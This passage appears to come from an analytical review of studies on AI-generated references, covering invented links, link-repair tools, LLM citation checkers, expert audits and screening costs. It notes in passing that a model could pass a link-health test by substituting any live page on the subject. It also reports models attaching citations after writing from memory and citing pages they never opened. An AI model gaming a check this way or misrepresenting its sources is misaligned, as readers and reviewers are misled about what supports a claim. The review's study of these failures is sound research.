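| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

(Six of the ten systems.)

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep-research systems invent links more often than models that run a simple search (10.7% against 4.8%). But Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of the deep-research links, and OpenAI's deep-research system invented links less often than the search models did on average.

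They also describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds. This is doubtful, because a real page that the archive never saved counts as invented, which makes the rates too high.

### Letting a model correct its own links

Rao and colleagues then gave three newer models a small program, urlhealth, that runs much the same test. While answering 435 questions, each model could test its links, replace the ones that failed and test again.

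| Model | Broken before | Broken after | Links the program could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The rates in the third column are probably too low, because they leave out the unclassified links in the last column. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclassified links from an earlier test in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share of unclassified links was dead here, about 1.2% to 3% of the links in the models' final answers were broken, which is still a large improvement.

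The method also needs a model that acts on the results. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, ran the program but kept proposing links that had already failed, and 7.5% of its final links were broken.

A more serious limit is that Rao and colleagues measured only whether the new links worked. A model could pass the test by replacing an invented address with the address of any live page on the subject. That would turn a fabricated reference into a quotation error, which is harder to notice.

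References to papers need a different test, since many have no link. The program in *CiteCheck* (2026) looks up references in outside scholarly sources and sorts them into exact matches, real papers cited with some wrong details, and references that match nothing.

Citation-checking tools can look better than they are if researchers test them on errors they made up. Rao and colleagues report that the system in *CiteAudit* (2026) correctly judged 97% of generated test cases but 90% of real ones. GPT-5.2's F1, a score that falls with both missed errors and false alarms, dropped from 96% on the generated cases to 33% on the real ones.

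Researchers do not dependably check AI-supplied references themselves. Rao and colleagues cite a survey in which 87% said they always verify these references, yet 42% pasted in reference data without checking it.

### Relevant pages that don't support the claim

Checking whether a cited page is on topic adds little. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, most of the pages the commercial models cited were relevant, but they supported only about half of a typical model's claims.

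Papers written by people show the same pattern. For *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024), life-science students compared 3,063 citations of 100 highly cited biomedical articles with the articles themselves and marked 1,200 (39%) as wrong. The cited article contained nothing relevant to the claim in only 217 of these, so even a perfect check of whether the article was on topic would have missed 82% of the errors.

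The 39% is not comparable with medicine's 17% because it includes 417 citations where the students could not tell why the author cited the article, a category that earlier auditors did not use. Without those, the rate is 26%.

The students also agreed poorly on which citations were accurate, with a kappa of 0.31 compared with an average of 0.73 in the medical audits. Others later reviewed and corrected the labels, but some of a checker's apparent mistakes on this collection are probably mistakes in the labels.

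### How many quotation errors can a language model find?

Telling a system to take more care has had limited effects, both in AI-Q and as a defence against false documents, so researchers have also tried to detect errors after the system has written the text.

In 2024, Sarol and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could check citations, giving it each citing sentence and the five most relevant sentences from the cited article. It recognised 90% of the accurate citations but very few of the inaccurate ones. Part of the problem was finding the right passage. Even when a search program selected 20 sentences from an article, it missed nearly half of those that student annotators had marked as evidence.

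*Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, a 2025 conference abstract by Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, tested newer models on the same collection. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, found 55 of 220 errors when given the citing paragraph and the full article. It found 113 (51%) when the researchers split the task into three steps: extracting the citing sentence, selecting the five most relevant sentences from the article, and judging the citation from those.

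Both procedures had an accuracy of 69%. The abstract doesn't include the number of false alarms, but it can be estimated from the other figures. The three-step procedure found 58 more errors, so with equal accuracy it must also have flagged about 58 more correct citations. If errors were as common in the test as in the whole collection, it flagged about one in five of the correct citations.

Sarol and colleagues then ran the three-step procedure on 2,898 other citations. It flagged 34% of them, which they take as confirmation that quotation errors are common. But a checker that flags 51% of wrong citations and 20% of correct ones would flag about 25% of all citations if only 17% were wrong (0.51 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.83), and 20% if none were.

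They also report that 98 of the 100 cited articles were misquoted at least once. But each article had about 29 citations in the sample. At a rate of one false alarm per five correct citations, nearly all of the articles would have been flagged at least once even if nobody had misquoted them.

### Rewriting the claim before checking it

*Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer checker that addresses the problem of finding the right passage. The researchers tested it on real citations from information science. Three specialists had graded 1,444 of these as accurate, a minor error or a major error, and their agreement (a kappa of 0.75) was much better than the students'. The researchers kept 144 of the graded citations for the final test.

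A language model first rewrites the citing sentence. It keeps only the part that the reference is meant to support, makes the cited study the subject, and joins separate claims with "and". For example, an author might write that doctors can prescribe opioids for use at home because addiction is rare among hospital patients given narcotics, and cite Porter and Jick for the second half. The rewritten claim would be that the study found addiction to be rare among hospital patients given narcotics. The model then searches the cited study's full text for up to ten relevant sentences, and a second model grades the claim against them.

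He and colleagues tested 18 models as graders, and all of them did better with rewriting. The average F1 across the three grades rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for older kinds of language model that they had trained for the task, and from 0.47 to 0.56 for general-purpose ones. The gains they report, 12% and 10%, are percentage points of F1, not relative increases. The best automated score was 0.69.

The comparison slightly favours rewriting, because each model's best result came from seven versions with rewriting and only three without. This imbalance can't explain why the same set of retrieved sentences gave the best result for all 18 models. The size of the gain is less certain, because most of the 144 test citations were accurate and a few errors could change a score noticeably.

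Most of the benefit came from better searching. With the original citing sentence as the query, a conventional search found 38% of the relevant passages and a language model found 50%. With the rewritten claim, the language model found 64%. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained models partly on 222 of the citations that Smith and Cumberledge had audited. The models did better when the researchers added the sentences most similar to the source's abstract than when they added its whole text or the sentences most similar to the citing sentence. The weakness of the citing sentence as a query may also explain this result.

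The checker costs about 1.2 cents per citation, or about 50 cents for a paper with 40 quotations. He and colleagues recommend it for screening, with an expert reviewing what it flags. They tested it only on papers from one field, not on AI reports.

A checker also has to notice small changes of scope. In *the handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought*, Schneider (2025) quotes a speech in which Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, said that 17% of citations "in the general literature" misrepresent the cited paper. But the meta-analysis Schneider links to, by Baethge and Jergas, covers only medicine. A checker that looked only for the number would miss this difference.

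Larger models alone may not solve misquotation. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared models on 14,274 pairs of biomedical claims and articles. The large models, from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-5, were right 72% to 74% of the time, and a far smaller model they trained for the task was right 73% of the time. They think ambiguous claims and wrong labels in the test data partly explain why the scores weren't higher.

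### Second-hand sources

Secondary quotations usually pass a support check. Sarol and colleagues found 82 in their collection but counted them as accurate when they trained and tested their models, so the models can't detect them.

They labelled a citation as indirect if the supporting passage in the source itself cites another work, which suggests a simple test. A program could look for such a reference and send the writer to the earlier paper, though it would also flag passages that cite another study only for comparison. The method in *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* goes further by following several citations back. To save money, it trains a cheaper model on a large language model's reasoning and sends only the difficult cases to the large one.

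AI systems can also cite an original that they never used. Rao and colleagues describe research by Wallat and co-authors in which the model added up to 57% of citations after writing from memory, attaching pages that seemed to match. A support check would pass many of these citations. Rao and colleagues suggest allowing a system to cite only pages it has opened, but they did not test this rule. The rule would have greatly affected GPT Luna 5.6, which opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

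### Evidence that the report leaves out

Checking that sources support the claims citing them cannot detect omissions. A report on muscle disease that cited only the four supportive papers in Greenberg's network could still have working links, relevant pages, accurate quotations and original sources for all its data.

A checker can find the missing papers only by searching for them, as the one in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) does. It reads the whole report for context and plans searches on one claim. It then summarises the documents it finds, asks detailed questions about each, and searches again if the evidence is still thin. A claim counts as supported only if no equally credible source contradicts it, so an accurate quotation from a discredited paper should fail.

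This catches some effects of omission, since a sweeping conclusion will often conflict with the studies the report left out. But the checker judges one sentence at a time, so a report could pass by stating only true findings that all favor one side.

### Specialists missed many of the planted errors

To measure how well a checker works, researchers need to know which claims are wrong, and they usually ask experts. In March 2026 Huang and colleagues published a test of such experts. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields like public health and environmental engineering. Each student proposed six questions in their own specialty, received AI reports on them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

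About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. For most of these tests, the researchers had taken a real sentence from a report and introduced an error, such as citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The other tests were narrow claims whose sources they had confirmed.

The specialists judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims contained a planted error. The specialists missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors (28% to 47%), depending on how many of their 56 mistakes involved the 23 sound claims.

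The task was harder than a medical audit because the specialists had to check each claim against all published research instead of one cited source. The 39% error rate therefore may not apply to auditors who compare a quotation with a paper.

### Labels that can be revised

Huang and colleagues propose treating the experts' labels as provisional. In their procedure, called Audit-then-Score, an AI checker judges the same claims and must submit its verdict and evidence wherever it disagrees with the current label. An auditor compares the checker's case with the reasons for the existing label and accepts whichever verdict is better supported. The researchers score the checker only after updating the labels with the accepted changes, and the next checker then challenges the revised labels.

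With the specialists as auditors and a stronger checker in each round, accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%. The auditors knew that both their own labels and the checker's could be wrong. The published percentages for the first round convert to these counts:

| Specialist's first label | AI checker | Claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
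| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted 80% of the valid corrections (32 of 40) and 17% of the mistaken challenges (4 of 23).

The procedure worked largely because the specialists and the checker made different mistakes. The specialists misjudged 56 of the 143 claims, and the checker misjudged 39. If their errors were unrelated, they would both misjudge about 15 claims (56 × 39 / 143), and they both misjudged 16. Two checkers built on similar models might share many more errors, like the three models that Thelwall asked about retracted papers.

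The main weakness, shown in the last row, is that a label is only looked at again if a later checker disagrees with it. When both sides made the same mistake, none of the 16 labels changed.

Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the claims a second time, since no group of experts rechecked their labels without the AI's arguments. The three later rounds together took only about a third of the experts' total time.

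Huang and colleagues' checker agreed with the final labels for 83.4% of claims when it ran on GPT-4.1 and 87.2% on GPT-5. The best competing checker agreed on 69.1%. The figures for Huang's checker are probably too high, because both versions were used in the audits and the specialists adopted many of their verdicts. On SciFact, an outside set of scientific claims, the checker agreed with 84.6% of the labels. The researchers raised this to an estimated 94.7% after reviewing the disagreements, but they did not review the agreements, so they would have missed any mistakes that the checker and the labels shared.

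Checking with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim, about a hundred times the price of He and colleagues' method. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

### Screening 100 citations

A checker's sensitivity is the share of wrong citations it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct ones it passes. Suppose a report has 100 citations and 20 are wrong. A checker with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 88% would flag 15 of the wrong citations and miss five. It would also flag about 10 of the 80 correct ones, so a reviewer would have about 25 citations to check.

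The published scores for Huang and colleagues' checker on GPT-4.1 imply roughly these rates, though for claims rather than citations. The table compares them with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 80%, which are close to the estimates for the 2025 medical checker.

| Sensitivity / specificity | Wrong citations | Found | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
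| 75% / 88% | 20 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 61% |
| 50% / 80% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 38% |
| 75% / 88% | 8 | 6 | 2 | 11 | 35% |
| 50% / 80% | 8 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 18% |

Even the weaker checker is useful. The 26 citations it flags include ten of the 20 errors, while 26 chosen at random would include about five on average. At eight minutes per citation, the rough estimate used for journal editors, reviewing the flagged citations would take about three and a half hours, compared with more than 13 hours for all 100.

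The last two rows show that when reports improve to only eight wrong citations, most flags are false alarms. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop looking carefully.

A system could skip the review and delete everything the checker flags. In the first row, this would leave 75 citations with five errors, an error rate of about 7%. It would also remove ten good citations, leaving the claims they supported without a source unless the system found new sources or deleted the claims too.

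Human review avoids most of that loss but adds mistakes of its own. Suppose the reviewer responds to flags as the specialists responded to challenges in the first audit. The reviewer would correct 12 of the 15 real errors flagged, leave three, and wrongly change about two of the ten correct citations flagged. The report would still have about ten errors, half the original number, including the five that the checker missed. A reviewer who only has to compare a sentence with a page has an easier job than those specialists, so the report should usually end up with between five and ten errors.
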